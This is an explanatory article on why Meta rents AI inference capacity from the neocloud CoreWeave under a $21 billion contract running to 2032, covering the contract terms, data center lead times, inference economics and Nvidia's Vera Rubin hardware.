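# Why Meta rents AI computing capacity from CoreWeave while building its own data centers

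## What are neoclouds, and why does Meta need so much computing power?

On March 26, 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, raised its planned spending on a data center in El Paso, Texas, from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion, according to an update to Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025). Two weeks later CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out computers built for artificial intelligence (AI), announced that Meta would pay it about $21 billion for computing capacity through December 2032. It is not obvious why a company spending so much on its own data centers would also rent from someone else.

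CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out computers built for AI. Meta is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies (like Amazon, Google and Microsoft) that run data centers on the largest scale. Some parts of an AI data center take years to get and others take months, which helps explain why a hyperscaler might rent from a neocloud.

### What an AI data center consists of

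A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. Building one requires land, a connection to the power grid, a cooling system, servers (the computers that do the work), and a network that connects the servers to each other and to the outside world.

Getting power is usually the slowest part. A large AI data center draws as much electricity as a city, and few places have that much to spare. The utility has to study the new load, put up transmission lines and substations, and sometimes wait for new power plants, which can easily take several years. In El Paso, Meta says it has paid for the new lines and substations under an agreement with the local utility. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* that Meta will commission ten new power plants to run Hyperion, a larger campus in Louisiana.

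Constructing the building typically takes another year or two, though this can overlap with the utility's work. Crews install the cooling system during construction. Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that give off a lot of heat when packed closely together, and liquid removes that heat better than air does. Meta's El Paso data center will use a closed loop that recirculates its water. Meta broke ground there in October 2025 and the site is due to open in 2028, a timeline of more than two years even though it is Meta's 29th data center.

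Servers take less time to set up than the building that houses them. Buyers order them well ahead, and there can be a long wait for the newest chips, but once a hall has power and cooling, technicians can install, wire up and test the racks in weeks or months. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the document with which the company offered its shares to the public in March 2025, calls part of this testing burn-in. Technicians run new hardware continuously under stress so that weak components fail before a customer depends on them. Servers also go out of date much sooner than the building. Meta says it designed El Paso to hold both today's traditional servers and later generations of AI hardware.

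A company that already has a building with power can generally offer new capacity within months, while starting from an empty plot takes longer. Lead times vary a good deal from site to site, and a delayed chip order can hold up a finished building.

Because power is so often the limit, the industry measures data centers in watts rather than floor space. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. El Paso will grow to 1 GW and Hyperion to 5 GW, and Deutscher counts four Meta sites in all that should each provide more than 1 GW. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs draws around 120 kilowatts, so after an allowance for cooling, a gigawatt could run roughly half a million GPUs. Watts don't measure computing output, though, and a newer chip may do several times the work of an older one on the same power.

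### Training and inference

An AI model is in practice a long list of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the correct output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time it answers a request. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the model uses its parameters to calculate one word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

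Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs suit this work because they do thousands of simple calculations at the same time, while the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer works quickly through a few long chains of instructions. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images for video games, which also requires many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI developers use.

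The costs of training and inference grow for different reasons. Training a model may occupy many thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, usually in one cluster (a set of machines wired together to work on a single task). It ends when the model is finished, although a developer that wants to keep up will soon start training the next one. Inference continues for as long as people use the product, and its cost depends on how many people use it, how often they make requests and how much computation each request takes. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question, can need a lot of computation per request because a single instruction may set off hundreds of runs of the model.

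CoreWeave announced the April contract as capacity for inference, so what Meta is renting is mainly a means of running models for its users.

### What a neocloud sells

A cloud company owns computers and lets customers use them over the internet. The general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer a wide range of services. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* says these clouds were designed around CPUs, for jobs like web hosting, online shops and databases. A customer can rent a small slice of a machine for an hour. The cloud company makes these slices with virtualization, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

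A neocloud sells a narrower service. According to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Files for IPO*, CoreWeave offers "bare metal" machines, which leave out the virtualization layer so the customer gets the hardware's full performance. It also provides a managed version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, and its own tools for spotting failing machines and replacing them before they interrupt a job.

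CoreWeave also sells on different terms. Its large customers typically rent a whole cluster for a fixed term, about four years on average. They pay 15 to 25% of the price in advance and the rest monthly. Many contracts in this business are take-or-pay, which means the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the machines. This arrangement is more like leasing an office building than paying an electricity bill, and it explains how a computing contract can run to the end of 2032.

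Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out Nvidia GPUs in very large numbers, as neoclouds do, and differ from them in emphasis. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, was promoting his company when he compared its cloud to a Maserati and the general clouds to minivans, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). Hyperscalers can also be neoclouds' customers as well as their competitors. The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which has one of the world's largest clouds, accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so Meta's decision to rent is less unusual than it may look.

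### From Ethereum to the Nasdaq

CoreWeave began in New Jersey in 2017 under the name Atlantic Crypto. Its founders, including Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, had been commodities traders, and they used GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners' computers raced to solve numerical puzzles, and the winner earned new coins. GPUs were good at these puzzles for the same reason they are good at AI.

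Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018 and mining became unprofitable. According to The Next Web, the founders saw that machine learning researchers wanted the same processors the founders had collected for mining, and had trouble getting them from conventional clouds. They renamed the company CoreWeave in 2019 and started renting out the GPUs. The shift to AI was gradual. The Block reports that CoreWeave was already doing AI work before the Merge, the 2022 change to Ethereum that ended mining on that network, and focused more heavily on AI afterward. ChatGPT came out a few months after the Merge, and demand for GPUs rose sharply.

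CoreWeave's revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, but it lost money in both years, with a net loss of $863.4 million in 2024. By the end of 2024 it had 32 data centers and more than 250,000 GPUs, according to Renaissance Capital (2025), a firm that follows new stock listings. A single 1 GW site could run perhaps twice that many GPUs today. Meta was already one of CoreWeave's customers at the time.

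CoreWeave went public at $40 a share and began trading on the Nasdaq on March 28, 2025. The offering raised $1.5 billion, less than half of Renaissance Capital's upper estimate of $3.5 billion when the company filed. Revenue still grew, reaching $5.13 billion in 2025. Meta signed its first large contract with CoreWeave, for $14.2 billion, in September 2025 and added $21 billion in April 2026.

### Meta's business and its uses of AI

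Meta gives its main products away and sells advertising. In the first quarter of 2026, the quarter before the CoreWeave announcement, ads brought in $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion in revenue, according to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The share was still about 98% in the third quarter, for which EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026) reports $63.06 billion in ad revenue out of $64.60 billion.

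This makes Meta an unusual hyperscaler. It runs data centers on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's, but it had no cloud business when it signed with CoreWeave. If Amazon builds more than it needs, it can rent the surplus to its existing cloud customers, while Meta had to find a use for everything it built. That may change. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that selling computing power "makes sense" and that the company was exploring it. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, points out that a cloud is a lower-margin business that Meta has never run, and that Meta would compete with neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN while remaining one of their biggest customers.

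For now, Meta uses the computing for its own products. The oldest use is ranking. More than 3.5 billion people open at least one of Meta's apps each day, and each time, models run inference to estimate which posts they will watch and which ads they will act on. Larger models tend to make better estimates but cost more to run, so Meta tries to use them where the extra computation will be worth the expense. On the April call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, described an ad system that sends a request to a heavier model when a sale or other result for the advertiser looks more likely. Extending it to actions people take outside Meta's apps raised the rate of such results by 1.6%. She also credited ranking changes with a 10% rise in time spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos.

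These are Meta's own measurements, and outsiders can't easily check them. But they do show why Meta would spend money on more computing power. Ad revenue is $55 billion a quarter, so a 1% increase would bring in another $550 million every three months, enough to pay for a lot of inference.

A newer use of Meta's computing power is Meta AI, the company's assistant. Since the spring of 2026 it has run on Muse, a family of large language models from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta set up this research group after a model release the year before that Singh (2026) calls underwhelming in *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal*. The first model, Muse Spark, answers questions in the Meta AI app and in chats across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its successor, Muse Wonder, came out in October and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several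 benchmarks, according to Deutscher. To stay at that level, Meta has to keep training new models, so it needs capacity for training as well as for inference.

Meta also wants computing power for AI agents. In April Zuckerberg said that Meta was building a personal agent that would work "day and night" on its user's goals, and a business agent to help companies find and serve customers. Li told investors that Meta's spending would support training, but was mainly meant to provide the inference capacity to deliver such agents to billions of people. This demand was still mostly a forecast. Meta's early business agents were handling 10 million conversations a week, ten times as many as in January, but this was small compared with Meta's 3.5 billion daily users, and most businesses were paying nothing for the service. Ranking and advertising already make money, while agents are a bet that as many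 people will want one as Zuckerberg expects. They could also need far more computation per person than a feed of videos does.

Meta's capital expenditure, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The $34.9 billion was more than half of Meta's revenue for the quarter. Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the full year.

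Even so, Meta has found it hard to judge how much capacity is enough. On the April call, Li declined to give a spending figure for 2027 because the company was still working out its needs. She said "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs", even while Meta was adding capacity quickly.

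## What does the $21 billion contract commit Meta and CoreWeave to?

On March 31, 2026, Meta committed to pay CoreWeave about $21 billion for computing capacity until December 2032. CoreWeave has to deliver the capacity and keep it available. If it does, Meta almost certainly owes the money whether or not it uses the machines, and the published terms give neither company a general right to back out. These terms come from CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave has not published the order itself, so details such as the price per machine and the date payments start remain private.

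### How the master agreement and the order forms fit together

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta sets the general terms. They signed it in December 2023, and CoreWeave published a copy in September 2025 with some numbers and passages removed. The agreement covers terms that apply to any purchase, such as security, confidentiality, liability and termination. It doesn't oblige Meta to buy any particular amount.

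When Meta wants a block of capacity, the companies sign a binding order form that specifies what CoreWeave will supply and what Meta will pay. Large orders are for reserved capacity, which gives Meta exclusive use of a set number and type of machines for a fixed term. The $21 billion is for reserved capacity, though Meta can also use machines on demand and pay each month for what it used.

If an order form conflicts with the master agreement, the order form prevails. CoreWeave has published only the master agreement, so outsiders can't tell which of its rules, if any, the $21 billion order overrides.

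CoreWeave owns the machines throughout the contract. Meta may use them only for its own business, and needs CoreWeave's written approval to rent them out to anyone else. If Meta starts the cloud business that Zuckerberg said it was exploring, it would need that approval to resell spare capacity from CoreWeave. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval before subcontracting any of the work.

### The $14.2 billion order and the $21 billion commitment

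Meta's first large order, in September 2025, was for up to about $14.2 billion. CoreWeave's filing at the time listed an end date of December 14, 2031, and an option for Meta to expand its commitment through 2032. The order gave Meta access to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025).

The $21 billion commitment has two parts, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta ordered new capacity through December 20, 2032, and exercised an option in an earlier order form for additional capacity through April 10, 2032. CoreWeave doesn't identify the earlier order, but it is probably the September order, whose option ran into 2032.

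| Commitment | Announced | Value | Capacity runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 order | September 30, 2025 | Up to about $14.2 billion | December 14, 2031 |
| New capacity ordered in March 2026 | April 9, 2026 | Part of the $21 billion | December 20, 2032 |
| Option exercised in March 2026 | April 9, 2026 | Part of the $21 billion | April 10, 2032 |

CoreWeave hasn't said how the $21 billion divides between the two parts, so it is unclear how much of it was a new decision by Meta and how much was an expansion the companies had already provided for.

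Together the commitments total about $35 billion. If the option does come from the September order, it was on top of the $14.2 billion, so the sum shouldn't double-count anything. CoreWeave gave the same total, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026).

The total leaves out Meta's smaller orders. StorageNewsletter (2026) calls the latest order form the second under the master agreement, but Intrator had already mentioned "earlier contracts" with Meta in September 2025. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he said Meta had signed several new orders in the first quarter, including the $21 billion agreement.

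The $21 billion may also be a maximum. CoreWeave's April filing gives the amount Meta will pay as "approximately $21 billion", but its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report filed a month later, gives it as "up to approximately $21 billion". According to the April filing, the amount also depends on delivery, so Meta could pay less if CoreWeave supplies less.

### Whether Meta must pay for capacity it doesn't use

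The phrase "take or pay" doesn't appear in the master agreement. Several of its terms have much the same effect, though:

- Meta pays for reserved capacity on the schedule in the order form. Only on-demand use depends on how much Meta actually runs.
- Meta has no right to cancel just because its needs have changed.
- Meta can't hold back a payment to offset money that CoreWeave owes it.
- If Meta breaks the agreement and CoreWeave terminates it, Meta owes the remaining fees on all its order forms. CoreWeave may rent or sell the machines to someone else, and must then deduct what it earns from Meta's debt.

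Suppose Meta stopped paying with $10.5 billion left on the contract, and CoreWeave found other customers who would pay $7 billion for the same machines. Meta would still owe $3.5 billion. If market prices had fallen further, CoreWeave would recover less and Meta would owe more. Leaving the contract would therefore cost Meta the most when cheaper capacity is available elsewhere, which is also when Meta would have the most reason to leave.

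Meta's accounts support this reading. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's first-quarter accounts, includes cloud capacity among the company's "non-cancelable" contractual commitments. It separately reports an obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity from an unnamed cloud company. That obligation will shrink if the cloud company finds other customers. So Meta sometimes negotiates softer terms, and it distinguishes them from its firm commitments. The order form with CoreWeave could contain a similar concession, but nothing either company has published suggests that it does.

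### When payment starts

CoreWeave's filings give end dates for the capacity but no start dates. The usual assumption of a 2027 start fits what both companies have told investors. CoreWeave expected its first-quarter contracts to contribute mostly to its 2027 targets. Li said on Meta's April call that the cloud deals Meta was signing would come online over the rest of 2026 and during 2027. Neither statement gives a date for this order, and CoreWeave will probably deliver the capacity in stages as each site is ready.

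Meta may also have to pay part of the price before it gets any machines. CoreWeave usually takes 15 to 25% of a contract's price in advance, which would be $3.2 billion to $5.3 billion of the $21 billion. The master agreement has rules for refunding prepaid fees, so the companies allowed for prepayment, but it is unknown whether Meta prepaid anything for this order.

### What happens if CoreWeave delivers late

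Meta's commitment depends on CoreWeave meeting delivery and availability requirements, so Meta shouldn't have to pay for machines that never arrive. If CoreWeave delivers late, Meta's other options depend on the cause of the delay.

CoreWeave isn't liable for delays caused by events beyond its reasonable control, which lawyers call force majeure. The master agreement's examples include floods, strikes, pandemics and a regional shortage of adequate power. The last is a serious exception because the industry is so often short of power. CoreWeave has to notify Meta, estimate how long the problem will last and make reasonable efforts to overcome it. If the problem lasts long enough, Meta can terminate the agreement at no cost and get its prepaid fees back. Meta also stops owing fees for services it isn't receiving after a certain period, which implies that it may have to keep paying through a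 shorter interruption. CoreWeave removed the length of both periods from the published copy.

If the delay is CoreWeave's fault and serious enough to count as a material breach, Meta can give notice and then terminate the agreement unless CoreWeave fixes the problem in time. CoreWeave would then refund any prepaid fees for the remaining term. But the agreement generally rules out compensation for lost profits, interruption to Meta's business, or the extra cost of buying replacement capacity. It also caps CoreWeave's total liability at an amount that CoreWeave removed from the published copy.

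The order form may well be stricter. It could, for example, set delivery dates and reduce the price for each week CoreWeave misses them. Under the master agreement alone, Meta's main protection is that it can keep its money, which would do little to relieve the shortage of computing power that led it to rent the capacity.

A delay could also cost CoreWeave revenue permanently. CoreWeave subtracts amounts it may never earn because of late delivery when it estimates future revenue from its contracts, which suggests that a late start doesn't always push back the end date. If the Meta contract's end date of December 20, 2032 is fixed, a six-month delay to all the capacity would reduce Meta's payments by about $1.75 billion at the contract's average rate.

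Separate rules cover interruptions once the machines are running. CoreWeave can schedule up to 48 hours of maintenance each quarter, or about 2% of the time, and can also make shorter planned stops and emergency repairs. It isn't liable for damages from any of these. An exhibit to the agreement sets service-level targets, but the published copy gives only the exhibit's title. CoreWeave's quarterly report mentions credits to customers under availability agreements, so Meta may pay less if service falls below the targets.

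### How either company can end the contract

CoreWeave's April filing states only that either company can terminate "for cause". The master agreement allows this in two cases: if the other company commits a material breach and doesn't correct it within the notice period, or if it becomes the subject of bankruptcy or similar proceedings. US bankruptcy law often prevents companies from enforcing terms that allow termination because of bankruptcy, so Meta might find it hard to leave on that ground alone. If Meta repeatedly fails to pay, CoreWeave can terminate without giving it another chance to correct the breach.

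Either company can also terminate the contract if one of its direct competitors takes over the other. For example, Meta could do so if a rival bought CoreWeave.

Termination for cause can end every order form under the master agreement, so a serious dispute over the $21 billion commitment could also put the September 2025 order at risk. If both orders ended because Meta was at fault, it would owe the remaining fees on both. This makes it hard for Meta to abandon one commitment and keep the other.

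### Which quarter the order belongs to

Meta and CoreWeave signed the $21 billion order on March 31, the last day of the first quarter, and CoreWeave announced it on April 9. The figures both companies reported for March 31 already include the order, so adding $21 billion to them would count it twice.

The order is therefore part of the $99.4 billion revenue backlog CoreWeave reported for that date, which is its measure of contracted revenue it has not yet earned. In its first-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) listed the $21 billion commitment among agreements it signed in March, and Intrator counted it among the quarter's new business on the May call. He put the quarter's new commitments at more than $40 billion, so Meta's accounted for roughly half.

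CoreWeave doesn't break down its backlog by customer, but Meta's order may have added somewhat less than $21 billion to it. Nearly all of the backlog, $98.8 billion, is what accountants call remaining performance obligations, which CoreWeave reduces for expected delays, service credits and capacity it has the right to resell. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the backlog had grown to $104 billion by August.

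The order is almost certainly in Meta's first-quarter figures as well, as part of the $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments Meta had on March 31. Meta also disclosed that contracts it signed in April added about $24 billion. Unless Meta recorded the CoreWeave order late, that addition doesn't include it, despite the similar amount and the announcement date, because the order was signed before April. Meta names no suppliers in the note, so outsiders can't check directly.

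Li said cloud deals and infrastructure purchases had added $107 billion to Meta's commitments during the first quarter. If that figure includes the whole CoreWeave order, the order accounts for about a fifth of it.

### How large $3.5 billion a year is for Meta

The $21 billion averages $3.5 billion a year over the six years from 2027 to 2032. Actual payments will probably rise as CoreWeave brings more capacity online, then fall after the option capacity ends in April 2032.

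In April 2026 Meta forecast capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year, including principal payments on finance leases, according to Newsquawk's *Meta Platforms (META) Q1 2026 (USD)* (2026). This was nearly double the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The CoreWeave contract's average annual value is 2.4% to 2.8% of the forecast, which is small compared with Meta's own building program.

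Meta treats payments to outside cloud companies as an operating expense, like salaries, so the contract isn't part of its capital expenditure, and the 2.4% only compares their sizes.

Whether Meta buys or rents capacity affects when the cost appears in its accounts. If Meta bought $3.5 billion of servers in 2027, the full amount would count as capital expenditure that year. Depreciation would reduce its profit by $700 million a year if Meta expected the servers to last five years. If Meta instead rented $3.5 billion of capacity for 2027, its capital expenditure wouldn't change, and the full $3.5 billion would reduce that year's profit.

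The two sums also cover different things. CoreWeave's price includes housing, powering and maintaining the servers, which a buyer would have to pay for separately. But a buyer would keep the servers, while Meta will have none to keep in December 2032.

Meta's total expenses are a fairer comparison. In its results for the previous quarter, Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, including third-party cloud spending. The $3.5 billion for CoreWeave would be about 2% of that. It would be a larger share, about 7%, of the $47.65 billion in contractual commitments that Meta had due in 2027 as of March 31.

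### What the companies have not disclosed

The press release that CoreWeave issued on April 9 adds little to the filings. It describes the capacity as dedicated to Meta, spread over multiple locations, and including some of the first installations of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. The companies have not disclosed:

- how many megawatts of power the capacity will use
- how many GPUs it will include
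- which data centers will house them
- what Meta will pay per GPU or per hour
- what share of the capacity will be Vera Rubin rather than older hardware
- how much of the $21 billion is for the exercised option
- when each part of the capacity is due, and any penalty for missing the date
- how much, if anything, Meta pays in advance

Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether $21 billion is a good price for Meta without knowing the number and type of GPUs. The same sum could pay for less of the newest hardware or more of an older kind, and the two could provide very different amounts of computing. Meta is unlikely to release more details, because under the master agreement the terms and prices in an order form are CoreWeave's confidential information.

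## Why does the contract spread inference across several sites and use Vera Rubin?

Inference is easy to divide among data centers because most requests are independent, so different sites can answer them separately. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 platform, suits the work because much of inference is reading data from memory, and its GPUs do this more than twice as fast as the previous generation. Meta has not disclosed which workloads will run at CoreWeave, so these general reasons may not be the whole explanation.

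CoreWeave's April press release mentions inference only in the line under the headline. The main text refers to Meta's "development and deployment of AI", which could include training. CoreWeave promises Vera Rubin for only some of the capacity, so the rest may well be Blackwell.

### How a language model answers one request

When someone asks Meta AI to summarize a long message, software routes the request to a data center, then to a group of GPUs that already has the model in memory and room for more work.

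The GPUs first process the prompt, a step called prefill. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model processes them all at once. For each token, it produces two sets of numbers, called keys and values. The model uses these when it processes later tokens to find relevant information earlier in the text, through a mechanism called attention. The GPUs store the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so they don't have to recalculate them for every new token.

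In the next stage, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the GPUs can't work on the whole answer at once. For every new token, they have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory again.

A simplified example shows how differently prefill and decode use the hardware. Take a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, which occupies 100 gigabytes (GB). According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU can read 19.2 terabytes (TB) per second from its memory and do 17.5 quadrillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers. Each token needs roughly two calculations per parameter. At these ideal speeds:

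- Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes about 23 milliseconds of calculation but only 5 milliseconds of reading, because the GPU reads each parameter once and uses it for all 2,000 tokens. Computation is the limit.
- Generating one token for one person takes the same 5 milliseconds of reading but only about 0.01 milliseconds of calculation. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the GPU can read its memory, is the limit.

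A GPU that served one person at a time would therefore leave almost all its computing power unused during decode. Batching uses more of that power because the GPU reads the parameters once to generate the next token for many requests. With 100 short requests in a batch, each pass takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 5 but produces 100 tokens instead of one.

In a July 2026 benchmark, CoreWeave ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs, handling 16,384 requests at once. Each GPU generated about 6,500 tokens per second, or 27 tokens per second for each request, which is faster than most people read. Smaller batches would have given each user a faster answer but produced fewer tokens in total, so an operator has to trade speed against cost.

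Batching helps less with long conversations. Requests can share the parameters, but each one has its own KV cache. In a typical model of this size, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token, or 16 GB for an agent that has worked through 100,000 tokens. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so after loading the model it would have room for only 11 such agents. Reading all their caches would lengthen each pass from 5 to 15 milliseconds.

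This matters for Meta because agents need up to 15 times as many tokens as chatbots, by Nvidia's estimate. Operators can free GPU memory by moving inactive caches elsewhere. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists this as one use for the platform's faster link between GPUs and CPUs, and Hashrate Index describes a part of the platform that moves caches to ordinary storage drives. If the user sends a follow-up question, the system can fetch the cache instead of processing the whole conversation again. This works best when the follow-up goes to the same site, so requests aren't fully independent.

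### Meta's ad-ranking model

Meta also runs inference that generates no text. On the day it signed the CoreWeave order, Meta (2026) published an engineering post about its Adaptive Ranking Model, an ad system with about a trillion parameters that saves its heaviest computation for the most promising requests. The model has roughly 100 milliseconds to choose an ad before the delay becomes noticeable, while a chatbot can take several seconds to answer.

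Most of the parameters in such a model are in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each item, such as a product category or an advertiser. Meta's tables had grown to nearly a terabyte, more than any one GPU can hold, so Meta splits them across several GPUs. These have to look up the right rows and exchange them within the time limit.

Meta also had to cut the amount of calculation. Older ranking models process each person-ad pair separately, so with 500 candidate ads they would analyze the same person's history 500 times. The new model analyzes it once per request and reuses the result for every ad. Meta also uses less precise 8-bit numbers in the layers where this does little harm. Even after these changes, the GPUs do only 35% of the calculations they theoretically could.

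Meta says that since the model launched on Instagram in late 2025, it has raised ad clicks by 5% and purchases or other conversions by 3% among the users it targets.

The ranking model would benefit from Vera Rubin's fast memory and fast links between GPUs. But the post doesn't mention CoreWeave, and other work may be easier to move there. The ranking model needs up-to-date information about each person's activity, and sending it from Meta's data centers to CoreWeave's would use part of the 100 milliseconds. The delay matters less for an assistant or agent, and Meta wants new capacity mainly for agents. Meta therefore seems more likely to use the rented machines for language models, but this is a guess.

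### Why inference is easier to split up than training

A training run divides its examples among thousands of GPUs. At each step, every GPU calculates its own changes to the parameters. The GPUs have to combine these changes before any of them can start the next step, so one slow connection can delay them all.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 GB of changes in each step, at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data between two cities over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection would take four seconds, which could be longer than the calculation. Developers therefore prefer to train a model in one place.

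The GPUs used to train a model don't always have to be at one site. Nvidia reports that Google's Vera Rubin service can connect tens of thousands of GPUs at one site, or nearly a million across several. Special network equipment and training methods that exchange data less often make training across sites more practical. CoreWeave's use of several sites therefore doesn't rule out training, particularly if individual sites are large enough for smaller training runs.

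Each inference site needs its own copy of the model and an outside network connection. The prompt and answer are usually just a few kilobytes of text, and the sites don't have to exchange data while generating an answer.

The GPUs that work on a single request need fast links to each other. Many of the largest language models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into many smaller networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different GPUs, so data has to move constantly between those GPUs. CoreWeave says that efficiently serving DeepSeek-R1, which has this design, requires high-bandwidth communication. CoreWeave can put different racks in different states, but it wouldn't want to divide the work on one answer between those states.

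### Whether several sites deliver the benefits CoreWeave names

CoreWeave gives three reasons for using multiple locations: performance, resilience and scalability. It doesn't explain any of them, and they aren't equally convincing.

Performance could improve if the sites were closer to Meta's users. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometers through optical fiber, so a round trip across the United States takes at least 40 milliseconds. That would be a large part of the time available for ranking ads, but few people would notice it with a chatbot that takes several seconds to finish its answer. CoreWeave hasn't disclosed where the sites are, so it's unclear whether they are closer to users than one central site would be.

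Splitting the capacity across sites can reduce performance. Each site has to hold its own copies of every model it serves, and an unusually busy site may have to send requests elsewhere or make users wait. One large pool of GPUs handles uneven demand more easily.

Resilience is a better reason to use several sites. If a storm or an equipment failure shuts down one site, Meta can send requests to the others if they have spare capacity. To absorb the loss of one site, four equal sites could each run at no more than 75% of capacity, and two equal sites at no more than 50%. Meta could pay for less idle hardware by postponing less urgent work during an outage or by moving requests to its own data centers. Changing what a GPU runs doesn't have to take long, since Meta can load its ad-ranking model in under ten minutes.

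Using several sites also limits the damage from construction delays. Parameter reports that delays at one facility held up CoreWeave's service to a customer in late 2025. If all of Meta's capacity were in one building, a similar delay could hold up the whole order. But multiple sites wouldn't protect Meta from a fault in software that CoreWeave uses at every site, or from financial trouble at CoreWeave.

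Scalability is the strongest of the three reasons. Inference sites hardly depend on each other, so adding a site increases the number of requests Meta can serve almost in proportion to the site's size. CoreWeave can start using each building when it is ready, without waiting for a local utility to supply power to one very large campus.

### Whether any single site had enough power

CoreWeave may also have spread the capacity because it had no single site with enough power. This reason is inferred, and neither company has confirmed it.

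The contract's average value of $3.5 billion a year allows a rough estimate of how much power Meta's order needs. Meta's price per GPU is secret, but if we assume for illustration that it is $4 to $8 an hour, the money would pay for about 50,000 to 100,000 GPUs running around the clock. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so Meta's order would need about 125 to 250 megawatts.

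Meta's order is large for one CoreWeave site. CoreWeave's planned data center in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is to start with 100 megawatts and could later expand to 300, according to the company's results for the third quarter of 2025. Meta's order could fill the initial capacity. The fully expanded site could hold the whole order, but Meta might have to wait longer for the capacity.

Intrator described the shortage a little differently in November 2025. Parameter reports that he blamed a lack of "powered shells", finished buildings with an electricity supply where CoreWeave can install its equipment, more than a lack of power. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) still called power the industry's bottleneck. The difference may not matter much for Meta, because a region's spare electricity is of little use until someone has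 built a data center there.

CoreWeave already had 41 data centers in late 2025, and it may simply have put Meta's machines wherever it had space. The technical advantages of using several sites could be real even if they weren't the reason for the decision.

### What a Vera Rubin rack contains

The main Vera Rubin product is the NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The CPUs prepare data and run other software, including the tools that agents use.

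Each GPU has 288 GB of fast memory, or 20.7 TB per rack, and the CPUs can add up to 54 TB of slower memory. A network called NVLink connects the GPUs so closely that they can work as a single processor, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains. A model too large for one GPU can therefore use the memory of many. Separate switches connect the racks, and CoreWeave says its version of this network lets thousands of GPUs train or serve models as one system.

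The table compares the rack with the Blackwell-generation GB300 NVL72, the hardware in Meta's September 2025 order. The GB300 figures and the January Vera Rubin figures come from StorageReview, and the November figures come from Nvidia's product page.

| | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack, January 2026 | Vera Rubin rack, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 36 | 36 | 36 |
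| Peak 4-bit calculations per second, for inference | 1.44 quintillion | 3.6 quintillion | 3.6 quintillion |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | about 8 TB/s | about 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

During the year, Nvidia lowered Vera Rubin's specified memory bandwidth by about 13% and its NVLink bandwidth by about 17%. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that memory manufacturers were struggling to reach 22 TB per second, and expected the first shipments to be closer to 20. Comparisons from early 2026 therefore slightly overstate Vera Rubin's performance. Its memory is still 2.4 times as fast as the GB300's, a substantial improvement for decode.

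The table implies that computing power increases by a factor of 2.5, but chuanli11 gives a range of 1.6 to 5, depending on the type of calculation. Nvidia's peak figure for inference also applies only when the GPU can skip some calculations involving zeros, which isn't possible for every model.

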